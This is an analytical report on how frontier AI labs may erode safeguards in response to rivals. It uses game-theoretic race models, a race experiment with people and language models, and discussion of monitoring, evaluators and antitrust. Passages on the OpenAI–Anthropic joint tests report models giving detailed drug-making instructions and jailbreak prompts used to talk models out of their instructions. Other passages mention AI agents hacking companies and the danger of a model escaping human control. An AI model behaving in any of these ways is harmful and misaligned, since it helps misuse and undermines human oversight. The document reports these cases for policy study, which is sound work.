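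Theorists have reached similar conclusions about players who choose how much to cooperate. Wahl and Nowak (1999), in *The Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that cooperative strategies that can resist defectors start with a high offer and always offer more than the partner did in the previous round, but offer full cooperation only if the partner does. According to *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma*, however, uncooperative strategies can always invade eventually, even though a generous strategy does best against its own kind with or without errors.

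A lab's real safeguards may be stronger than its rival's in one area and weaker in another, so they can't be compared on a single scale. This makes misreadings more likely, but it also gives a lab more ways to claim that it is still more protective than its rival. OpenAI's clause does not require the company to restore its safeguards when a rival improves, so in the worst case the clause would work like the rule that only lets safeguards go down.

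### Sudden and gradual erosion

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which comparisons with competitors could weaken safety standards, even if every company judges its rivals perfectly. One is a race to the bottom, in which one company abandons good practice and many others quickly lower their safeguards to avoid a competitive disadvantage. The least responsible company then sets the standard for the industry. They think this could happen unless a government or regulator can intervene. Misreadings make it more likely, because a race can start when companies mistakenly believe that a rival has abandoned good practice.

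The other way is gradual, with each company making decisions that add only a little risk and nobody noticing the total. Suppose each lab treats an increase of up to 5 per cent in total risk as negligible whenever it compares itself with its rivals. If five labs each accept such an increase four times, total risk can grow by a factor of 1.05^20, or about 2.7. Each lab can correctly say that its latest decision added little, because its baseline already includes all the earlier decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in 2025 that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

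Gradual erosion is harder to detect than a sudden collapse and might attract attention only after an accident. A sudden collapse would probably cause a public backlash. Zhu found that three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This looks more like gradual erosion, though he did not show that the companies were reacting to each other.

### People in a simulated AI race

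All the cascades described so far depend on how readily one lab follows another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, offers some evidence on whether people follow a rival like this. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the race described earlier. Each player acted as a company. Each round, safe development moved the company forward one step and unsafe development one and a half, and whoever was ahead at the end won the prize.

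Unsafe choices also raised the chance of a setback in which the winner would lose everything. For a winner who had always played unsafe, this chance reached 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk and kept the money earned in each round.

People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, a comparison Domingos and Han had planned in advance. A player's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, did not predict unsafe play either.

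Domingos and Han's main results come from unplanned analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. A player's odds of playing unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so. For someone otherwise equally likely to play safe or unsafe, this raises the chance of playing unsafe from 50 to 70 per cent. In a more detailed model, the factor was about 1.8 for players who had themselves just played safe.

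Some of this may not be a reaction to the opponent. When Domingos and Han allowed each pair of players to have its own general level of unsafe play, the effect of the opponent's last move fell by more than half and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Some pairs may have been less careful than others throughout, so one player's unsafe choice predicted the other's without causing it.

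The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of playing unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when Domingos and Han left each player's first choice out of the model. Players who had just played unsafe did not become more careful as they pulled ahead.

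Domingos and Han also built a simplified model of the race in which players imitate successful strategies. Two of its four strategies copy the opponent's last move, but one starts safe and the other starts unsafe. When these two strategies meet, each player alternates between safe and unsafe for the rest of the race, as two tit-for-tat players do after a single mistake. When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, the model favours players who are always unsafe. At 60 per cent it favours copiers who start unsafe, and at 90 per cent it favours copiers who start safe.

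The experiment provides little evidence about misreading, because players saw exactly what their opponents had done. It is more relevant to the second step of a cascade, in which a lab responds to a rival's real relaxation of safeguards. Even there, the players differed greatly from AI companies. They were online volunteers who played a short game for small sums against one opponent, and unsafe play endangered only their own earnings. Companies have boards, lawyers and customers, and their unsafe choices can endanger other people too.

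### The same race with language models

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the race with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in place of people. In the first five rounds, people had played unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54 per cent.

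Players with similar averages could still behave differently. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each choice. The opponent's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the information the program used to predict people's choices, but only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people, at 51 per cent. Claude Opus 5's score of 43 per cent is misleading, because it almost always played unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its opponent was a copy of itself and did the same, so the opponent's move only revealed the level of risk.

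Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three to five players, using the two OpenAI models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed, so these results do not isolate the effect of more rivals.

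The instructions had a much larger effect. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

Such models may also not understand the race well. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Its choices also changed depending on which letters stood for "safe" and "unsafe". The seven main models may understand the race better, but Pham and colleagues did not report the same test for them. A lab or government that used language models to predict how rivals would react to relaxed safeguards could therefore get very different answers depending on the model and the wording.

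### What could stop a cascade

A measure against cascades can help even if it sometimes fails. In the table with five labs, reducing the chance that one lab follows another from 50 to 20 per cent reduces the chance of a complete cascade from 71 to 8 per cent.

Concern for reputation probably restrains labs most at the start. The first lab to lower its safeguards would have to explain itself to customers, journalists and its own staff, while the fifth could say it was following the rest of the industry. Reputation also works better against a sudden collapse in safeguards than against small steps that few people notice.

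Legal liability could deter the later labs more. They would probably argue that the harm would have happened anyway, but some courts would reject that argument, as in the asbestos example. Still, a distant lawsuit may matter little to them compared with losing customers this year.

Legal duties would stop a cascade most reliably if they set a minimum that did not depend on competitors. Existing rules are mostly weaker. In California, a company could cite a rival's relaxation as its published justification for changing its framework. If EU regulators decided that companies may not use rivals as a baseline for their safety measures, a competitor clause would be much harder to use in Europe.

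A company can also set such a minimum for itself, as Anthropic has done for chemical and biological misuse. A cascade in that area should stop at Anthropic if it keeps its word, but other labs could keep loosening their safeguards, and attackers could use those labs' models instead.

Finally, labs might hold back because they fear a disaster that would hurt them all. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, this fear alone was enough to hold them back when the yearly risk was above 30 per cent. The race experiment gives less reason for confidence, since people played no more safely when their maximum risk of losing everything was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. However, the sums were small, and people were risking only their own money.

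Fear and marginal risk also have opposite effects on a lab's caution as a cascade spreads. Suppose four of five labs have lowered their safeguards. The total danger is now high, which should make the last lab more cautious. But if the danger is misuse, and attackers can easily switch between models, the last lab's safeguards prevent very little, and the marginal-risk argument for dropping them is at its strongest. That argument does not apply to the danger that a model escapes human control, so the last lab would have good reason to keep its safeguards against that danger even if every rival had abandoned theirs.

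## Does knowing more about rivals make restraint easier?

Labs could prevent many cascades by interpreting each other's actions correctly. In economic models, though, knowing more about rivals only sometimes makes restraint easier. Prompt and accurate news of a breach helps, but a lab that knows exactly how close a rival is, or how little protection it can get away with, may be less careful than one that has to guess.

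### A race with a moving safety threshold

The most detailed model of the problem is in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by Fudenberg and Koh, the source of the earlier example with yearly risks of 10 and 30 per cent. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the total progress it has made. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

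While either firm is above the threshold, a disaster that ends both firms' profits occurs at a rate λ, called the hazard. At a hazard of 0.06 a year, the chance of a disaster within a year is 5.8 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard grow with the distance above the threshold, but a constant hazard makes the logic easier to follow.

Until a disaster occurs, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βB). α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers them. Both firms discount future profits at a rate r. A high r, like a low discount factor in the cartel examples, means they care little about the future.

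If both firms race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace, which means advancing at speed g and staying exactly on the threshold, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no danger. For a firm that earns 1 today, the two futures are worth

P = 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace

R = 1/(r + λ − (α − β)) if both race.

The hazard works like extra discounting, because a firm that may not exist next year puts less weight on next year's profits. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the growth both firms give up by slowing down together.

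A firm that slows down alone gives up more than it would if its rival slowed too. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the firm slows to speed g, it loses growth of (1 − g)α, because its own progress slows and its rival's does not. In return, it removes the danger until the rival catches up. Slowing down is worthwhile if λ is above (1 − g)α.

| Hazard λ | What can happen in equilibrium |
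|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | The firms race. They cannot sustain permanent pacing, whatever they threaten. |
| Between the two cutoffs | The firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. |
| Above (1 − g)α | The firms can pace, and racing whatever the other does is no longer an equilibrium. |

In the middle region, both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring this about alone. They can solve this problem if both adopt a trigger strategy, in which each paces as long as the other does and races forever after any departure. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, so pacing becomes possible at hazard levels where the firms would otherwise race.

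For example, suppose α is 2, β is 1 and r is 3, all per decade, and safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. Racing then raises a firm's profits by about 22 per cent a year and cuts its rival's by about 10 per cent, and a dollar next year is worth 74 cents today. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 per decade, or yearly disaster risks of about 5 and 10 per cent.

These results assume that the firms start on the threshold. If they are already above it, they have to pause and bear the danger until safety research catches up, and they may decide this isn't worth it. In the example, two level firms facing a hazard of 0.9 per decade will pause for up to about 15 months, but at 0.6 they will pause for only about four and a half months. If safety research needs longer than that to catch up, they race on, even though they would have paced had they started on the threshold.

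### How much delay can restraint survive?

A company works on a model internally before anyone outside sees it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. A rival sees the capability only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to bring in profits and create danger.

Suppose one firm secretly starts to race. When it deploys the first result, its rival notices and starts racing too, but the rival's faster progress takes another L to reach the market. During that time, the first firm sells ever better models against a competitor whose releases still reflect pacing. It also gains a lasting lead of (1 − g)L, because both firms race at the same speed once the rival responds.

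Write B(L) for the value of cheating in this way. With a constant hazard, it is a weighted average of two simpler values:

B(L) = (1 − w)U + wR, where U = 1/(r + λ − α + gβ) and w = e^(−L/U).

U is the value of cheating if the rival never notices, and R, as before, is the value of racing if both firms start at once. With no lag, w is 1 and the cheat gets only R. As the lag grows, w falls towards 0 and the cheat's payoff approaches U. The firms can sustain pacing as long as B(L) is no greater than P, so the longest lag they can tolerate, L*, satisfies B(L*) = P.

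In the example, P is 0.4. At a hazard of 0.9, U is 0.417 and R is 0.345, and the two sides balance at a lag, L*, of about 0.61 decades. At a hazard of 0.6, U is 0.476, R is 0.385, and L* is about 0.09 decades.

| Hazard per decade | Yearly risk above the threshold | Gain from cheating if nobody ever notices | Loss if the rival races at once | Longest tolerable delay, L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 25% | 0% | None |
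| 0.6 | 5.8% | 19% | 4% | 0.09 (10 months) |
| 0.7 | 6.8% | 14% | 7% | 0.20 (2 years) |
| 0.8 | 7.7% | 9% | 11% | 0.35 (3.5 years) |
| 0.9 | 8.6% | 4% | 14% | 0.61 (6 years) |
| 1.0 | 9.5% | 0% | 17% | Any |

When the hazard is lower, a firm is less likely to lose everything in a disaster. This makes getting ahead unnoticed more profitable and the threatened race a weaker deterrent, so there is less room for delay in noticing a cheat. At a hazard of 0.6, a cheat stands to gain 19 per cent and to lose only 4, so even a short head start makes cheating worthwhile. Above the upper cutoff, the firms can pace however long the delay, because each would slow down even if its rival did not.

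The tolerable delays in the table depend on how fast AI moves. If all the rates were five times as high, the delays would be a fifth as long. At the hazard where the limit is now six years, it would be about 15 months, and where it is now ten months, it would be two. Monitoring therefore needs to speed up in proportion to AI progress.

Delay is less of a problem in ordinary repeated games. In *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (2011), Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers showed that sufficiently patient players can still cooperate when news of each other's moves arrives late and at random. A player who cheats in those games gains for a few rounds and then play goes on as before, whereas a firm that cheats in the model of AI competition keeps its lead.

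The news in this model is late but never wrong, so the threat of a race deters both firms and neither has to carry it out. Short delays therefore do no harm, unlike the false alarms in Green and Porter's model, and restraint fails only when the delay exceeds L*.

Suppose we add false alarms to the model, so that false news of a breach arrives once a decade on average and starts a permanent race. At a hazard of 0.9, the arrangement loses only about 4 per cent of its value to the firms, because they discount profits heavily and the race is probably years away. They would still have good reason to keep to the arrangement if they noticed real cheating quickly. The public would be much worse off. Without false alarms there is no risk of disaster, but with them there is a 63 per cent chance that the race begins within ten years, and the race eventually leads to a disaster.

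### Waiting for proof that a rival has stopped

Restraint can also depend on learning that a rival has stopped. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm advances until it decides to stop, and it can't start again. Only advancing is dangerous, so once both firms have stopped, they keep earning profits safely. A firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay, and until then it can't tell whether the rival is still racing.

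If each firm is sure that the other is rational, even slow news is enough to rule out endless racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, if the rates are read as yearly, endless racing is an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average.

This changes if each firm thinks the other may be the kind that never stops, whatever the danger. A firm that stops while such a rival continues still faces the danger and also falls behind. With the same rates, if each firm sees only an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop at all, the outcome depends in an odd way on how fast news arrives.

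| Average delay of the news | What can happen |
|---|---|
| 3 years | Willing firms may both stop at once, or both may race for ever |
| 1 year | Both race for ever |
| 6 months | A firm may be willing to stop first, so the race need not be endless |

When news about rivals is slow, two willing firms can stop on the same day without waiting to check on each other, because a firm that waited for proof would have to race through years of danger. Faster news makes waiting less dangerous, so each firm prefers to see the other stop first, and neither does. A firm will stop first only when news is faster still, because it can then expect a willing rival to follow soon.

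In the example, better monitoring causes this harm only if each firm puts the chance that the other is willing to stop between about 7 and 12 per cent. Firms that trust each other more never reach a stage at which only racing is possible, and firms that put the chance below about 5 per cent race however quickly they get news.

Under Anthropic's Appendix A, the duty to match careful competitors begins only with strong evidence about all of them, which is somewhat like waiting for proof. If every lab had only that rule, none would have a duty to go first. But Anthropic paused in November without any such evidence.

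### Why a clearer common signal cannot hurt

Noise is a different problem from delay. Michihiro Kandori proved in 1992 that when all players watch the same imperfect signal and base their behaviour only on it, a more accurate signal never makes cooperation harder. The intuition, as Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) explain in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, is that players who get a better signal can always agree to blur it again.

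The simplified price-war model shows how. Its signal was bad 10 per cent of the time if the firms complied and 50 per cent if one cheated, and the agreement was worth at most 8.75 to each firm. Suppose the false-alarm rate falls to 5 per cent. The firms could still get 8.75, because publicly reversing 5.6 per cent of the results at random would recreate the old signal. Using the new signal as it is raises the maximum to about 9.4.

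The argument fails when firms have private evidence, because they cannot make one another ignore it. A firm that learns something useful for cheating will use it, even when every firm would have been better off if none had known it.

### Information that helps the cheat

According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, more information has at least three effects on a cartel. It helps members detect cheating and adjust their prices to market conditions, but it also shows each member when and how to cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky illustrate the last effect with two sellers who each take a cart of either ice cream or umbrellas to a park. If neither knows the weather, one can bring ice cream and the other umbrellas, and each expects half of a monopoly's profit. If both hear a forecast, they bring the same goods and compete.

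The same thing can happen in the earlier example of price wars in good times. In a boom, each of the two firms had to lower its price from $50 to about $15.50, because the temptation to undercut was too great. Each firm's profit averaged about $1,600 per period. If neither firm knows whether there is a boom until after it has set its price, a firm that undercuts gains $2,500 on average but loses future profits worth about $3,060. Both therefore keep the price at $50 all the time, and each earns $2,500 on average. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, study an intermediary, such as a pricing algorithm, that sees demand or costs and chooses what to tell the firms to maximize their joint profit. They find that it does best by hiding information selectively.

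Some real cartels have kept members from seeing one another's sales. Members of the isostatic graphite cartel passed round a calculator into which each secretly typed its sales, so that they learned only the total. Each could work out its own market share but not the others'. Members of the plasterboard cartel reported their sales to an industry group, which returned only aggregate figures. These cartels were already breaking the law, so they are unlikely to have hidden the individual figures to comply with it.

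A bid-rigging cartel described in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, is a clearer case. When its members feared that one of them might break the agreement, the firm chosen to win kept its bid secret from the firms chosen to lose. If the others know that the winner will bid $100,000, one of them can bid $99,900 and be sure of the contract. If they know only that it will bid somewhere between $90,000 and $100,000, a rival that bids $95,000 has an even chance of losing and would earn less if it won. A calibration in the published version of the paper (2026) suggests that choosing the bid at random could raise the firms' profits by about 56 per cent.

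Labs could use precise information in the same way. In the earlier example, if OpenAI knew that a careless rival's protection was 2 out of 10, it could lower its own to just above 2. If it knew only that the rival's figure was between 2 and 7, it would have to stay above 7 to be sure of keeping its promise to remain more protective. But this uncertainty protects the public only if the lab is honest about it.

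Sugaya and Wolitzky's result on secrecy holds for cartels that divide a market into home territories, with each firm staying out of the others'. Firms in such a cartel can easily detect entry, so knowing conditions in another firm's territory is useful only for invading it. In other work, Sugaya and Wolitzky show that full transparency is best when firms compete repeatedly on output and face a straight-line demand curve, as in the example with two firms and a price of $100 minus total output. Wolitzky told MIT News (2018) that economists still lacked a thorough account of when more information helps collusion and when it hurts.

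The timing of reports matters as well as their detail. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, showed that when monitoring is imperfect and players are patient, reporting accumulated evidence more often can make cooperation harder. In the payment scheme with reports every two periods, a firm paid only if both signals were bad, which halved the average loss from false alarms. If the firm had learned after the first period that its signal was good, it could have cheated in the second without risking punishment.

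With reports every three periods, the loss would fall by two-thirds, but the necessary punishment would rise tenfold, from 12.5 to 125. A firm with a discount factor of 0.95 values the whole agreement at about 19, so a punishment of 12.5 would be credible but one of 125 would not. If a firm breached the agreement by releasing a dangerous model, less frequent reports would also leave the breach undetected for longer, exposing the public to the risk until the next report.

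### Knowing who is ahead

In all these models, firms use information to judge whether a rival is keeping its side of a bargain. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead examines what happens when teams learn how capable their rivals are. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and it chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster. The teams also share a level of enmity, e. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, it doesn't mind who wins.

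In a race between two teams with a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, each has an even chance of winning if neither knows any capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety slightly, by an amount x, raises its chance of winning by x/2. But it adds a risk of x in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway. At full safety these effects cancel out, so neither team gains by lowering its safety.

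If both teams' capabilities are public, the more capable team always wins, and it takes only as much care as it can without falling behind. When enmity is 1, its safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of full safety. With a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. In three races out of four, the lead is too small for full safety.

| What the two teams know | Risk of disaster with μ = 2 and enmity 1 | Risk of disaster with μ = 0.5 and enmity 0.5 |
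|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both cases. But when capability counts for less and the teams are less hostile, as in the last column, full information is safer than each team knowing only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to share what they know in such situations, and to keep it private when capability counts for more or the teams are more hostile. They admit that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

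This model has one race in which each team chooses its safety once, so it omits the main benefit of monitoring, which is that a team can respond later to what a rival did. It also treats information as all or nothing, while real developers know only some things about each other. Fudenberg and Koh cite a 2024 article by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, as a study of how such uncertainty about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety.

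Telling rivals that a lab is ahead is different from telling them how it got there. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete to be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, where each lab bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. In the paper's scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get there from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. At the shared speed that would be best for them as a group, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4 per cent. In the model, if every lab published its research findings immediately, they would choose the slower speed on their own, because none could get ahead.

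The scenario's main inputs are judgements, not measurements. Gan notes that real publication would also fall short of the ideal, because labs publish late, keep some research private and have foreign competitors who could use what they release. Auditing how much computing power a lab uses for safety would not have the same effect, because it would not reduce the reward for being first.

### Which assumptions do AI labs meet?

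None of these models describes AI labs exactly. The table lists the assumptions that matter most.

| Assumption | Conclusion that depends on it | Do AI labs meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| News of a breach is late but accurate | Restraint survives delays of up to L* | Only partly. Labs do see releases late, but they can easily misjudge a rival's abilities and safeguards. |
| The danger falls between the two cutoffs | Fast news matters at all | Nobody knows. Labs do not agree on the size of the risk, and misuse might harm the public without ending their profits. |
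| A firm that stops cannot start again | Somewhat faster news can destroy restraint | No. Anthropic announced its pause with a planned end. |
| Everyone acts on the same signal | Better signals never hurt | Only partly. Labs read the same system cards, but also run private tests. |
| Players are patient and can threaten large losses | Less frequent reports reduce false alarms | Doubtful, since labs make few releases at the most dangerous levels and may expect one to be decisive. |
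| Each firm has its own market | Secrecy helps restraint | Mostly not. The leading labs sell similar products to the same customers. |
| One race has one winner | Knowing who is ahead increases the danger | Unclear. Several labs have stayed close to the front for years, but some expect automated AI research to change that. |

Under the assumptions that labs come closest to meeting, more information about breaches should make restraint easier, especially if every lab receives it at the same time. At present, labs can test a rival's abilities imperfectly on the day of release, but many of the rival's safeguards stay hidden. So labs have a fair idea of how close the race is, which may tempt them to cut corners, but much less evidence of whether their rivals are cutting corners too.

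## Who could supply trustworthy information about rivals' releases?

Labs already get some information about rivals' releases from other labs, outside reviewers, governments and an industry body. This information can prevent a false alarm only if it covers safeguards as well as capabilities, arrives before the lab has to decide how to respond, and comes from a source the lab has reason to trust.

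### Labs testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models to keep them from interfering with the tests. That makes sense for studying what a model will do under pressure, but the results describe a model with some of its protection switched off.

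According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), OpenAI's o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. A competitor who read only that could easily conclude that OpenAI had released three models without proper safeguards.

The tests themselves can also go wrong. Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini on OpenAI's jailbreak tests overall, but in one scenario the program that graded the answers had made mistakes. Once OpenAI allowed for them, Claude did about as well as o3. Tests can just as easily make a rival's model look safer than it is. To see whether users could talk a model out of its instructions, OpenAI replayed prompts its testers had developed against OpenAI's own models. Claude resisted them better than o3 did, but testers might have found weaknesses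 in Claude if they had spent the same effort on it. OpenAI warned readers not to treat the results as a like-for-like comparison.

The results also came late. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 in early August, so a lab deciding how to respond to that model learned nothing about it from them. Trust was less of a problem because, although each company had a commercial reason to make the other look bad, each knew the other was publishing on the same day and could object to anything unfair.

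The closest thing to a successor appears to be OpenAI's safety cooperation with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that it had been going on for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing could reduce catastrophic risks. If labs tested each other's models before release, the results would arrive in time, but each lab would also learn what its competitor was about to launch.

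### Reviewers with inside access

A reviewer independent of both labs can see more without that side effect. METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the best example so far. METR saw private data and was less sure than Anthropic that the July models were still below the threshold for automated research. Rivals have good reason to believe a reviewer that publishes such a disagreement. But the review covered automated research, not protection against misuse, and it came out after the models were in use.

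In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to doing this immediately and asked governments to require it of the other companies.

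Embedded evaluators could greatly reduce false alarms. In the earlier example, a lab raised 21.5 alarms for every 100 rival releases and was right about 8 of them. Suppose the lab had to check each alarm with an evaluator inside the accused company, who confirms 90 per cent of the true alarms and mistakenly confirms 5 per cent of the false ones. About 7.2 true alarms and 0.7 false ones would be confirmed, so 91 per cent of confirmed alarms would be right, compared with 37 per cent of alarms without the evaluator. The evaluator must see things the lab cannot, so that the two don't make the same mistakes, but it needn't be exceptionally accurate.

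The evaluator could also limit its answer to whether the rival's safeguards meet a given standard. Attackers would then learn nothing about how the safeguards work, and the lab would not learn how far it could lower its own.

So far this works in only one direction. Evaluators inside Anthropic could stop other labs from misjudging Anthropic, but Anthropic would learn nothing about labs that don't host evaluators. The evaluators would also need permission to answer a competitor's question, and Amodei's summary of their role doesn't mention a duty to do so.

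### What governments know and what they publish

Governments are better placed than any lab to see several companies' unreleased models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI the day before OpenAI published its blueprint for federal rules on 2 June 2026. The order called for a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models before release. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) adds that earlier reports had mentioned 90 days.

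The review comes early enough, but rivals learn little from it. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that officials would not release information about the arrangement. Suppose the government tests lab B's model, finds its safeguards adequate and raises no objection. Lab A sees only that B has released a model. It can't tell whether officials tested the safeguards or only the capabilities, or whether B took part at all.

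Rivals can see some government actions. Officials put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days, and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners. Rivals could conclude that the models' capabilities worried the government, but not that the safeguards were weak, because a sufficiently capable model might worry officials even if its safeguards were good.

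The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capability in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months in 2025, according to Just Security. A lab arguing that attackers have other options could cite this neutral estimate instead of its own. But the estimate does not show how well any particular company protects its model.

Disclosure laws improve on voluntary publication. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours. Under the EU's code of practice, companies give regulators a full report on a model's risks and safeguards, while the public may get only a summary.

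A company that makes false statements under such laws risks a penalty, so rivals have more reason to believe those statements than a blog post. The Californian summary is due at release, in time for most decisions. But companies may withhold trade secrets and details that would weaken their security, and rivals are most likely to misjudge the safeguards that this withheld information describes. The fuller reports go to officials, and none of the three sets of rules entitles a lab to ask them whether its suspicion about a competitor is correct.

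States could adopt stronger rules. On 3 September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called recent reports of AI agents hacking companies a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

### The Frontier Model Forum

The labs also have their own body for exchanging information, the Frontier Model Forum. According to Just Security, its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI and smaller companies do not belong to it.

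The Forum's experience with distillation suggests that its members cannot talk very freely. Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, and American labs accuse Chinese competitors of doing this to their models on an industrial scale. All the members would benefit from stopping it. Yet the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that because of antitrust law, members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. If they are this cautious about a common opponent, they are unlikely to question one another closely about a careless release.

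### Why safety information can look like collusion

Cartel members police one another by exchanging information. The sugar refiners' audits and investigators helped them avoid retaliating against members who hadn't cheated, but the Supreme Court ruled their practices illegal. A system that let labs check one another's releases would share many of these features.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds, including agreements to limit output, are usually illegal "per se", so the court does not consider the companies' reasons.

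*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines the antitrust risk of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other labs, which stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, because the labs have no agreement, but a formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se. Separate contracts between each lab and the same auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's products.

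Felstead mainly argues that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification, verification, and consequences for breaking the rules, also help to prove an agreement. Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a poor defence. When a professional body of engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered public safety, the Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

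Preventing a false alarm takes much less coordination than a pause. If lab B tells lab A that a classifier would have blocked the answers A found worrying, neither has agreed to restrict anything. This is probably lawful in most cases, but a lab's lawyers have to be confident of that before they let a researcher share the information. That can be slow, according to Just Security, because the analysis depends heavily on the facts of each case, official advisory opinions often take months, and in late 2024 the antitrust agencies withdrew the general guidelines companies had relied on since 2000. A misunderstanding that two engineers could settle in an afternoon may therefore last through a whole release.

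### The lawsuit and the request for a waiver

In September 2026 the dispute reached the courts. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote that the US government should mediate or at least enable talks between labs, and would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin the work.

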